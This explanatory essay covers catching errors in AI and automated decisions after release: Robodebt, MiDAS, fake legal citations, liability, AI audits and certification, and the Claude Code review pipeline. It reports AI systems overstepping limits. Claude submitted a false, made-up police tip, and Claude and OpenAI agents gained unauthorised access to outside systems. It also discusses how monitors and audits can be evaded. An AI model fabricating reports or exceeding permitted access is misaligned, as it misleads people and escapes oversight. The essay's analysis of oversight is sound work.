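People rarely complain about an error that benefits them, and those harmed by one must notice it and have the time, knowledge and confidence to contest it. Suppose half of the 400 wrong reports favour the customer, for example by recommending too large a refund. If half of the customers harmed by the other 200 notice the error, and a fifth of those complain, the organisation receives 20 complaints. That is about 0.02% of the 93,500 reports it released, while the true error rate is 0.43%.

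Complaints can even rise as errors fall. In the second month below, the organisation has halved its errors, but it has also started to explain each recommendation in plain language and attach a complaint form:

| | First month | Second month |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong reports released | 400 | 200 |
| Reports with an error that hurts the customer | 200 | 100 |
| Customers who notice | 100 | 80 |
| Customers who complain | 20 | 40 |

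A manager who judged the agents by complaints would conclude that they had become twice as bad.

Appeals have the same weakness. If 1,000 people appeal and 600 win, the organisation has made at least 600 wrong decisions by the tribunal's standard. The 60% rate can't be applied to all its decisions, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. A small number of appeals doesn't show that errors are rare, either. Some people never open the letter or don't understand it, and someone whom a system leaves off a list without notice may not know there was a decision to appeal.

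### Robodebt and MiDAS

Two public schemes show how long errors can continue even when people complain. Both used fixed rules written by people, not a language model, but they are relevant because they issued decisions in bulk without an official checking each one, and left the recipients to find the mistakes.

Australia's Robodebt scheme aimed to recover overpaid welfare benefits from as far back as 2010–11. It relied heavily on "income averaging", according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), which summarises the official inquiry's findings. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office held annual figures, so the scheme spread a year's income evenly over 26 fortnights.

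Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and correctly reported no income while claiming benefits. That is A$26,000 for the year, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. The scheme would calculate a debt as if this person had earned A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits and hidden it. To disprove the debt, the person might need payslips from years earlier.

The scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business, an Australian trade publication. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 of them. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims at more than 500,000.

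The share of wrong decisions depends on the standard used to judge them. Some recipients had probably been overpaid. But an average was not evidence of what anyone had earned in a particular fortnight, so every debt based only on averaging was wrong by the legal standard.

Officials had plenty of warning. Public criticism was heavy by the end of 2016, about 18 months after the scheme began, and it continued for almost three more years. During that time, a federal appeals tribunal repeatedly rejected income averaging, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. Each ruling helped the person who had appealed, but the government kept using the method against others. Many recipients couldn't respond to the letters because of disadvantage, disability or distress.

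The Federal Court found the Robodebt scheme unlawful in late 2019. In 2020, the government settled a class action for A$1.2 billion. It also cancelled all debts based wholly or partly on averaging, according to the published summary of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. In September 2025, the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, decided whether people who claimed unemployment benefits had committed fraud. In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a federal appeals court summarised the claimants' account of how it worked. The system looked for mismatches between workers' and employers' records, then sent the worker a questionnaire. If the worker didn't reply within ten days, the system found that they had committed fraud. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped using once their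 benefits ended.

Bridge Michigan reports that MiDAS wrongly flagged about 40,000 people with valid claims, and that its designers intended it to run without human oversight. The state began to measure the errors only after journalists and lawyers had pursued the matter:

- In autumn 2015, about two years after the system began making these findings, the state's unemployment agency said staff would start double-checking them.
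- In April 2016, Michigan's Auditor General found that the agency needed to explain better to people why it was accusing them, according to FOX 17 (2016).
- In December 2016, a review found that 93% of the fraud findings made by the computer system were wrong, as The Washington Times (2017) reports.
- In 2022, the state paid $20 million to settle a class action.

The 93% figure covers only some of the fraud findings from those years. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) describes a wider review of about 28,000 cases from 2013 to 2015, in which staff had so far reversed 47.5% of the cases they re-examined that year. That rate is still high for an accusation that could cost someone tens of thousands of dollars.

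In both schemes, a single bad rule produced the same error for many people, so investigating one complaint properly could have exposed thousands of other cases. A language model's mistakes vary more from case to case, which makes them harder to trace to one cause. But every report from the invented organisation's agents depends on the same model and prompt, so a faulty instruction in the prompt could do as much damage as a faulty formula.

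### Court filings with invented citations

Courts are better placed to catch errors after release. An opposing lawyer has a strong motive to check every case a filing cites, and can find out in minutes whether it exists.

The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of court decisions about filings containing material that an AI system invented, usually citations. The database had about 712 cases at the end of 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025) and 2,334 by late November 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026).

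The quarterly figures for 2026 fell from 462 to 435 and then 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter. Charlotin attributes the fall mostly to better AI models and tools, and doesn't consider the problem a major one. But some of the fall may disappear as more cases are found. The 2026 figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from before 2026, over 200 more than the database held when the year began. Charlotin has apparently kept finding old cases, so the counts for recent quarters will probably grow too.

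Most of those responsible aren't lawyers. A separate British collection reached 100 entries in October. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) provisionally classes 64 of them as involving people who represented themselves and 18 as involving lawyers. The collection includes suspected and disputed cases as well as confirmed ones.

Courts often stop at a warning. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 587 US entries involving lawyers in Charlotin's database in October. It found professional sanctions in 116 of them and a sum of money in 158. The median sum was $3,000 and the largest was about $110,000.

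Judges have been harsher on lawyers who weren't candid. In *Fletcher v. Experian* (2026), a federal appeals court imposed a $2,500 penalty and wrote that it would probably have imposed less if the lawyer had accepted responsibility and been more forthcoming. In *Lnu v. Blanche* (2026), another appeals court suspended lawyers from practising before it for six months and fined them $2,500 each, noting that prompt disclosure and an apology might have reduced the penalty. This gives lawyers a reason to report their own errors, and an organisation could give its staff the same reason by being more lenient with those who report theirs.

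Even for court filings, nobody knows the error rate, because Charlotin's database doesn't cover fake citations that no judge discussed, and there is no count of all filings written with AI. Misstatements of real cases are also harder to catch than invented cases, because the opponent has to read the judgment to find them.

### A false tip that nobody noticed

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed the incident on 9 October, along with other cases in which Claude had acted in ways the company didn't intend.

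Claude's task was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which had a form for tips about a killing. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's account of the instructions, which barred Claude from logging in, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but didn't rule out submitting forms. Claude wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description in the area", although the page contained no description of the killer.

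Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days after Claude submitted it, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The company told the police on 7 October. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that officers then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to investigators. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

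The tip did little damage only because a spam filter happened to catch it. Otherwise, detectives might have spent time looking for a witness who didn't exist. The usual signals, such as complaints, couldn't have exposed the tip because the police never read it. Only Anthropic had the logs, and nobody there found the entry for more than two months. The company has since switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

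### Tracing and withdrawing related errors

Once an organisation knows about one error, it can look for others with the same cause. Suppose a customer of the invented organisation complains about a wrong payment date, and staff discover that the agent misreads the date format on one supplier's invoices. They could then proceed as follows:

1. Search the records for every report that used this supplier's invoices. Suppose there are 1,200.
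2. Stop anyone from relying on those reports until someone has checked them.
3. Have a program compare the dates with the invoices. Suppose 300 are wrong.
4. Send corrections to the 300 customers, and to any department or company that received the reports.
5. Undo the consequences, for example by paying refunds that the organisation wrongly refused.
6. Fix the cause and add a test for it.

One complaint has led to 300 corrections, including for customers who would never have complained. An organisation can trace the error behind a complaint only if its records link each report to the sources it used.

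Finding errors after release also depends on searching the right records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes Claude models gaining unauthorised access to outsiders' systems during security tests that were supposed to have no internet connection. The company scanned about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. It later found a fourth in transcripts of tests with internet access that the scan had missed.

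Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million, or about 2%. Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents again, but no others as severe. Rediscovering the known incidents is a useful check on the search, but a limited one because there were only four. A search that caught only half of all such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time.

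A correction also has to address the conclusions that depended on the error. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* (2025), lawyers deleted invented cases from a filing but left in the statements of law that those cases had supposedly supported. According to Vaquill, the court held that this was not a correction and called it a cover-up.

Rudge raised a similar concern about Deloitte's revised report, which replaced some invented references with several real ones. This suggested to Rudge that the original claims hadn't rested on any particular source. The government department said the report's substance and recommendations hadn't changed. That may be true, but it would be easier to accept if Deloitte had shown the basis for the recommendations before it had to replace the references.

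### Who answers in law

The best-known ruling on a company's responsibility for its chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024. After a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that Moffatt could buy a ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days. Another page on the site ruled out applications after travel, and the airline refused to pay.

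Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected it. The tribunal held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and that Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the site against another. It awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees.

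The decision doesn't bind other courts, and it rests on negligence. The tribunal found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. A company that could show it had tested its chatbot thoroughly might therefore escape liability, even if the chatbot gave the same wrong answer.

Later laws and rulings also keep responsibility with people and organisations:

- In California, since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't escape liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The statute, AB 316, leaves other defences open, such as that the harm was unforeseeable.
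- In US courts, the lawyer who signs a filing is responsible for its citations, whatever tool produced them. In *United States v. Farris* (2026), a lawyer had used a product made for the legal profession, and the appeals court warned that the risk of errors remains even with tools from trusted providers.
- Some courts have written the duty into their rules. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2026 rule change under which filings must verify that the authorities they cite exist and that the citations are accurate.
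- In the European Union, a revised Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI systems, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person won't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, only that a defect caused the harm, and a court can presume a defect if proving one is excessively difficult.

The EU directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost personal data. Someone who loses only money because of a wrong report would have to rely on other law, such as contract or negligence. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make such claims easier to prove when they involve AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

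### Whether liability can replace inspection

An organisation that has to pay for all the harm its errors cause has a reason to buy every check that prevents more harm than it costs, and it probably knows better than a regulator which checks those are. It may therefore seem unnecessary for anyone else to insist on inspection.

The argument works only if people notice the harm, can trace it to the organisation and can collect compensation. Suppose each of the invented organisation's 200 harmful errors a month costs a customer $500, or $100,000 in total. A better check would cost $20,000 a month and halve the errors. If the organisation compensated every customer, the check would save it $50,000 a month in compensation, so it would buy the check. But if only 20 customers complain and it pays only them, it spends $10,000 a month on compensation. The check would then save it $5,000 a month, so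 leaving the errors in would be cheaper.

Higher damages could restore the incentive. The law and economics scholars Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell argued in 1998 that if a wrongdoer pays for only some of the harm it causes, courts should multiply the damages to make up for the rest. Here one harmful error in ten leads to a payment, so each customer who won a claim would receive $5,000 instead of $500. But a court would have to know how many errors went unreported, and the organisation could estimate that only by inspecting a random sample of its reports, so liability would still depend on inspection.

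Moffatt's case met all three conditions. Moffatt knew what the ticket had cost, had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer and was claiming a sum that an airline could easily pay. Even so, most people wouldn't go to a tribunal over a few hundred dollars.

The false police tip failed the first condition, because the police didn't know they had received it. Tracing fails more often when several agents and companies contribute to one result. If three firms' agents handle the same figure, a buyer who relied on it may be unable to prove which firm made the mistake.

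A small company may go bankrupt before it has compensated everyone it harmed, so it has little reason to prevent losses larger than its assets. Money also can't undo some kinds of harm. The Robodebt inquiry heard from people about the trauma and fear that the debt notices had caused, which a refund years later doesn't remove.

The incentive is even weaker in public agencies because taxpayers pay the compensation. The officials who ran Robodebt and MiDAS didn't have to pay the settlements themselves, and much of the money came years after the decisions. Where errors would be large, irreversible or hard for victims to see, an organisation therefore needs to inspect output before release, however generous the compensation would be.

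## Outside auditors and certificates

Customers can't see an organisation's logs or samples, and they have reason to doubt its self-reported error rate. SNAP's reported error rates fell sharply when state reviewers biased their own samples. An independent auditor can examine the logs and samples, but two favourable audit reports may support very different conclusions.

### What an outsider can examine

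Suppose the invented organisation hires an auditor to reassure its customers. The auditor could examine four things:

| What the auditor examines | How | What a good result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Reads policies and risk assessments | The organisation has a suitable written procedure | Whether anyone follows it |
| The working of controls | Picks some reports and looks in the log for each required step | Staff and software followed the procedure | Whether the procedure catches errors |
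| The system | Runs the agents on the auditor's own test cases | The agents do well on those cases | How they do on real files |
| A sample of outputs | Re-examines random reports against the customers' files | The error rate is below some limit | Whether a particular unread report is right |

If the organisation's second agent passes every report it receives, the auditor may find nothing wrong in the documents or the log. The auditor would discover the problem quickly by planting some wrong reports or by re-examining enough released reports.

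An auditor's access limits what they can do. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) describes three levels of access. A company's own teams can usually inspect everything, including the training data. Trusted outside auditors typically see documents and run tests under controlled conditions. Independent researchers and users can only try inputs and observe the outputs.

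Auditors also need an agreed standard. Vadlamani and colleagues cite the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica argued that the tool was biased because it wrongly labelled Black defendants high-risk more often than white defendants. The developer replied that a given score meant the same chance of reoffending for both groups. The two sides reached opposite conclusions because they defined fairness differently.

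### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for AI *management systems*, meaning the policies, roles and routines through which an organisation controls its use of AI. An organisation that follows it has to assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, decide how to handle those risks, monitor the results, audit itself and correct faults. An annex lists 38 controls, including ones for testing and event logs. An organisation can leave out a control if it justifies doing so.

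The International Organization for Standardization, which publishes the standard jointly with another body, doesn't issue certificates. Separate certification bodies do, usually in three steps:

1. The auditor reads the organisation's documents and judges whether it is ready for a full audit.
2. The auditor interviews staff and inspects records to see whether the organisation does what the documents describe. It must deal with any serious gaps before it gets a certificate.
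3. The auditor returns for a smaller audit each year. The certificate expires after three years unless the organisation passes another full audit.

A certificate names the organisation, the standard and the activities it covers. Customers should check the activities carefully, because a company may have one department certified but not the one that writes their reports.

The certificate contains no error rate because the standard sets no maximum. Each organisation chooses its own objectives and ways to measure them. If the invented organisation aims for fewer than 3% wrong reports, the auditor can check that staff took the monthly sample, that managers saw the result and that they acted when it was too high. An organisation with a target of 10% could earn the same certificate. The auditor mostly samples records about the process and doesn't normally recheck whether each report is right.

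*Product certification* applies requirements to the product itself. For a kettle, a laboratory might test whether the design is electrically safe, and an inspector might then check that the factory keeps making kettles to that design. The rules for certifying management systems forbid companies from putting the mark for that certification on a product or its packaging, because buyers could mistake it for product certification.

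Even a product certificate for an AI agent would establish less than one for a kettle. Kettles from the same production line are nearly identical, but an agent's reports all differ, so good results on test cases are weaker evidence about the next report.

### Whether certified organisations do better

ISO 9001, a much older standard for quality management, works in a similar way, and researchers have studied its effects for decades. Levine and Toffel (2010) compared certified companies in California with similar uncertified ones, in a sample of nearly 1,000. The certified companies survived longer and their sales grew faster, but their total costs from workplace injuries did not clearly fall.

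Higher sales after certification don't prove that quality improved. Terlaak and King (2006) found that American factories grew faster after certification, but that operational improvements didn't explain the growth. The effect was larger where buyers found it harder to learn about suppliers. This suggests that the certificate helped factories win customers whether or not it improved their products.

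A product can fail badly even when its maker's quality system is certified. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made breast implants, and the German certification body TÜV Rheinland assessed its quality system under European law. TÜV Rheinland made eight announced visits between 1998 and 2008, but never inspected PIP's business records or had the implants tested. In 2010 French regulators found that PIP had been using cheaper industrial silicone. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that such certification bodies have no general duty to test devices, examine business records or make surprise visits, though they must act on evidence that a device may not meet the requirements.

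There seems to be no comparable research on whether organisations with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate produce fewer wrong AI outputs. Such research would have to allow for the possibility that careful organisations are more likely to seek certification, since the certificate could then predict better work without improving it. For now, the certificate is evidence that an organisation has a procedure and follows it.

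### Grading an auditor's independence

Professional codes generally treat an auditor as either independent or not. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) proposes grading three things separately: who controls the auditor, how much technology the auditor shares with the audited system, and who could have altered the evidence.

| Grade | Who audits | Shared technology | Evidence |
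|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or the people who run it | Same model, prompts and tools | The agent's own account |
| 1 | Another team in the same reporting line | A different version of the model, but some of the same tools or safeguards | Logs that the provider controls |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited company pays | A different developer's model and different tools | Signed logs, with an outside witness to reveal later changes |
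| 3 | An auditor that a third party, such as a regulator, appoints and pays | No shared AI component, or fixed checks that anyone can repeat | Records from protected hardware that also prevents the provider from inventing them |

The overall grade is the lowest of the three, because a company needs to exploit only one weakness to get a good report it doesn't deserve. If a regulator's auditor uses the company's own model and relies on the agent's account of its work, the audit gets a 0. Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge that equal grades in different columns don't necessarily give equal protection, so the three grades are more informative than the lowest one alone.

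Their protocol has seven steps:

1. List the agents, their tools and their permissions, including those of any agent the auditor uses.
2. Record who pays, hosts and can instruct each party.
3. Compare the two sides' models, tools and safeguards. If either side withholds this information, the grade for shared technology can't exceed 1.
4. Collect the evidence and grade it by the weakest record on which the conclusion depends.
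5. Test how the audited agent behaves, including under attack.
6. Have a named person, never an AI system, sign the opinion. That person must be free to withhold it.
7. Report the opinion with the three grades. If anyone has measured the auditor's catch rate and false-alarm rate, report both.

Ghanem and Al-Bander apply this to an imaginary agent that compares invoices with orders and deliveries. The company's internal auditors check it with a second agent that uses the same family of models and the same connections to company data. They also rely on the provider's logs. The audit gets a 0 for shared technology, and therefore a 0 overall, even though a real team carried it out.

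They then estimate how many faults such an audit would uncover. They assume that 90% of the second agent's misses have a cause it shares with the first, so it would catch only about 9.9% of the faults the first one missed. They also assume that the internal team reports 60% of what it finds. The chance that a fault is found and reported is therefore 0.099 × 0.6, or 5.9%. This figure applies to two of the four types of fault they consider. The chance is zero for the other two, which are an employee rewriting the log and the two agents colluding.

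The average across the four types rises to 84% with an outside firm, a different developer's model, fixed rules for matching invoices, and records from protected hardware. None of these figures was measured, and the 5.9% would change with the assumptions. The zero for a rewritten log is more reliable, because the auditors have nothing to compare the log with.

Evidence that nobody has altered can still be incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a register of 3,413 web addresses in which 74 readings had stopped exactly at the software's size limit. A signature on one of those records would be genuine, but it would cover only the beginning of the page. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want each important record to show whether the observation finished, what it was drawn from and what it left out. Otherwise, an auditor might mistake a signed log of the invented organisation's released reports for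 a log of everything its agents wrote.

### How much access an auditor needs

Auditors usually ask for more access to a model, and companies resist because they want to protect trade secrets and private data. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested whether more data or computing power could make up for less access. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied how much of the audited model's internal calculations the auditor could see, how many queries it could make, and how large the auditor was.

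- *Fairness.* The auditor estimated how differently a model treated two groups of people, using 1,650 small models built for the purpose. More queries and a larger auditor helped more than access to the model's internals.
- *Manipulation.* The auditor had to detect when a developer had answered a query with the model's response to a different input. Here, access to the internals was decisive.
- *Lies.* The auditor judged whether replies from four large language models were lies. Seeing one layer of the model's internal calculations was crucial, but seeing more added little. With unfamiliar types of lie, more access didn't always help, while a larger auditor did.

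The auditors in these experiments learned from examples with known answers, which a real auditor may not have. Other methods might do better with the same resources. Still, the results suggest that a company and an auditor can sometimes bargain, for instance by agreeing on more queries instead of deeper access.

None of the three tasks was to find wrong reports. An auditor may not need access to the model's internals to do that. They need the reports, the customers' files, a complete list from which to draw a random sample, and enough time to judge each report properly.

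Auditors often get much less access than they would like. After OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation. Goyal and colleagues report that they had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance. They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

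### What the White House accord requires

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed a voluntary agreement with President Trump, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

1. Controls monitor what a company's most advanced models can do and how they behave, including cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks. The controls should also keep models from hacking other systems.
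2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company deals with the problems.

SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have since agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that no date is set for the auditors to finish.

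The auditors are to assess whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", according to the text quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*. That could mean checking that a monitor is switched on, or planting dangerous behaviour to see whether the monitor detects it. Neither check would measure how often the company's models make ordinary mistakes, so a business that uses one to write reports couldn't infer from a favourable audit that the reports are accurate.

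Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't specify who may act as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. An auditor might assess controls it had helped to design, or agree to leave out the largest risks. The gap is real, although Desai runs a company that sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter requirements.

Some AI companies have already chosen outside evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, along with SecureBio and Accenture. A METR team is getting access similar to an employee's. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November and presented them as part of its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they are getting less than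 the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

An outside reviewer can add to a company's own risk assessment, as METR's first results under this arrangement show. Anthropic had assessed the risk that its models would speed up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed an early warning threshold.

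However, readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers. METR was free to disclose the removal and whether its findings depended on the missing material.

### Checks on checks

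Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, gave the best-known critique of outside auditing in *The Audit Society* (1997). Britain had greatly expanded auditing in hospitals, universities and local government, and Power argued that the audits were examining the work itself less and less.

The argument is that auditors can't watch every operation or mark every exam, and often lack the expertise. They instead examine the organisation's own system for checking quality, which is cheaper. Organisations then build systems that leave good records, because auditors can examine records. The audit establishes that checks exist, but people take it as assurance that the work is good. After a scandal, people usually demand more auditing, although hardly anyone has measured what the existing audits achieved.

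Power described two ways auditing can go wrong. The paperwork may become separate from the real work, so that staff satisfy the auditor and carry on as before. Or the work may change to suit the audit, as when a teacher spends time documenting lessons instead of preparing them.

The accord fits this pattern closely, since only the first of its four layers deals directly with the models, and the other three check the first layer or one another. But Power's case interprets how auditing developed and doesn't measure how often audits fail. Checking controls can also be worthwhile. For instance, an auditor can discover that nobody has kept logs, which is a serious problem, without reading any reports.

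Courts have a similar difficulty with government agencies. In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026) argues that American courts have increasingly reviewed agencies' procedures instead of their conclusions. Judges can verify that an agency kept a record and gave reasons, but they usually lack the expertise to establish that a technical conclusion is correct. Caputo quotes Justice John Paul Stevens on a technical dispute over air pollution: "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." When judges do review a conclusion, they often ask only whether it is plausible.

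More procedure doesn't necessarily solve this. A recent change to one number in the US limits on fine-particle pollution took three years, drew 700,000 public comments, and came with a 200-page explanation.

Caputo proposes *deference to audit* for agencies that use AI. An agency would keep a file on each system's purpose, testing, monitoring and versions. Courts would defer to the agency if it had audited the system against set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy. One evaluation could support thousands of decisions, so the work of oversight would grow more slowly than the number of decisions.

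Whether outside audits would improve on current practice depends on what the auditors check. If a benefits agency's auditor had re-examined a random sample of decisions, a judge would have evidence of their accuracy, but if the auditor had only confirmed that the agency tested its system, the judge would be deferring to another record of procedure. Either way, a person who appeals still needs someone to review the decision in their case.

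### Audits that retest outputs

Audits can avoid much of Power's criticism by examining the work itself. An auditor who draws 300 released reports at random and checks each one against the customer's file gets some evidence of the reports' quality, regardless of how good the paperwork is. Federal officials do this for SNAP by re-examining some of the cases that state reviewers have already checked.

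Publishing the method and results adds a second protection, because outsiders can then criticise the audit. They might notice that it excluded the hardest cases or defined errors too leniently.

Desai describes a joint offering from the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, and AIUC, which certifies AI agents. It combines an accountant's examination of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of its agents. Regular retests matter because an update can change an agent's behaviour long before a three-year certificate expires.

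Tests still have to resemble real work. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution while they lasted. An organisation could give its agents more computing time, or add reviewers, during an audit. Auditors can make such preparation much harder by sampling reports that customers have already received.

Retesting also costs more than reading documents, and publishing the results won't expose errors the auditors missed unless someone else re-examines the same reports.

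### Who pays the auditor

Most auditors work for the organisation they audit, which can choose a more lenient firm next time. In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) studied industrial plants that had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Under this usual arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but independent measurements showed that 59% did.

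For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accurate reports. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants then reduced their pollution. Because the researchers made the changes together, the experiment can't separate the effect of the source of the money from that of the repeated measurements.

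AI audits have no such arrangement yet. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation and no standard for what evaluators may see or how they should report. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. On Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale, an auditor that a company chooses and pays can score at most 2 for independence.

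An auditor can have ties other than money to the company it audits. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it is too small, some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. METR itself disclosed the social ties, and its published disagreement with Anthropic is some evidence that these ties haven't silenced it. But an evaluator that can lose its access has a reason to be careful about how it disagrees.

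The invented organisation could copy much of the Gujarat arrangement without waiting for a regulator. Its largest customers or its insurer could choose the auditor and set the fee in advance, and a second auditor could re-examine some of the reports the first had checked.

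## How organisations combine the checks and choose what people read

Every check misses some errors, so organisations run several in sequence and reserve human review for the outputs that most need it. Two accounts from autumn 2026 describe such arrangements in detail, one from a software team and one from researchers who couldn't read everything their agents wrote.

### How the Claude Code team reviews a change

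Claude writes about 90% of the code in Claude Code. In *How the Claude Code team does code review* (2026), Wang and two colleagues explain how their team checks it. They prefer to ask what could go wrong with a change and which check, human or automated, would catch it. They think that whether a person read the code is a poor guide to its safety.

A typical change goes through these steps:

1. Before opening a pull request, Claude runs the tests, builds the program and shows the output. A second agent reads the edited lines in a fresh conversation.
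2. Automated checks run on every pull request, including tests on several operating systems. A failure blocks the merge.
3. Several AI agents look for bugs in parallel. Other agents vote on each finding, and the system ranks those that survive by severity.
4. A separate AI review looks for security problems. An open finding from either review blocks the merge.
5. A classifier judges how risky the change is and decides whether no person, one person or two people must approve it.
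6. The automated checks run again on the latest version of the code with the change applied, because two changes that work separately may clash.
7. Anthropic's own employees use the new version first, with the change behind a switch that can turn it off. It then goes to users who get the latest releases, and later to those on a slower, more stable version.
8. The author and an engineer on call watch for problems. They can turn the change off, fix it or reverse it.

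This team still has people review the riskier changes, whereas StrongDM barred human code review entirely. The team aims for most pull requests to merge with at most one person involved, who can be the author, and with no rise in reversals or incidents. To see whether it is saving people's time, it tracks how many human approvals and comments each pull request gets and how long each one waits for a person.

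Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that the share of the company's pull requests receiving substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after it introduced AI code review. These figures don't measure how many of the comments were right or how many bugs the reviews missed.

The team tests the reviewer as well as the code. Paddo (2026) explains in *Claude Reviewing Claude*, a developer's commentary on the process, that every past incident becomes a test case. The team drops any change to the reviewer's instructions, tools or model that doesn't raise its score. Past incidents are a good source of reference labels because each is a real error that escaped, but they include only errors that somebody noticed.

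The team also limits reviews between agents to three rounds, after which the reviewer asks the author to rethink the change. It set this limit after one pull request went through more than 50 rounds overnight.

### Sorting changes by risk

Changes to some parts of Claude Code always need a person's approval, whatever the classifier decides. These parts include billing, the program that installs updates on users' computers, and the files that define the automated checks. An agent that could edit those files unsupervised could switch off the checks on its own work. An agent's approval never counts as a person's, according to paddo.

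Since November, Anthropic has sold a version of this process called Claude Ship, so the company has a commercial interest in making the process look good. *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* (Osmani, 2026) describes a command that opens a pull request and then handles failed checks and reviewers' comments for up to seven days. The command does not submit changes to files that set rules for Claude or for the automated checks, so a person has to submit those changes.

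Customers write their own approval rules. Anthropic's *Claude Approvals* gives the example of requiring two people to approve billing code but only one to approve test data that has passed AI review. When several rules apply to a change, the strictest takes precedence. A team can first run its policy in a mode that shows what the outcomes would be without enforcing them.

The same documentation warns that a change can still merge when nobody but its author has looked at it:

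- The author can count as one of the required people, so a rule that asks for one person may not bring in anyone else.
- If a rule asks for no people, a change written by a bot can merge unseen.
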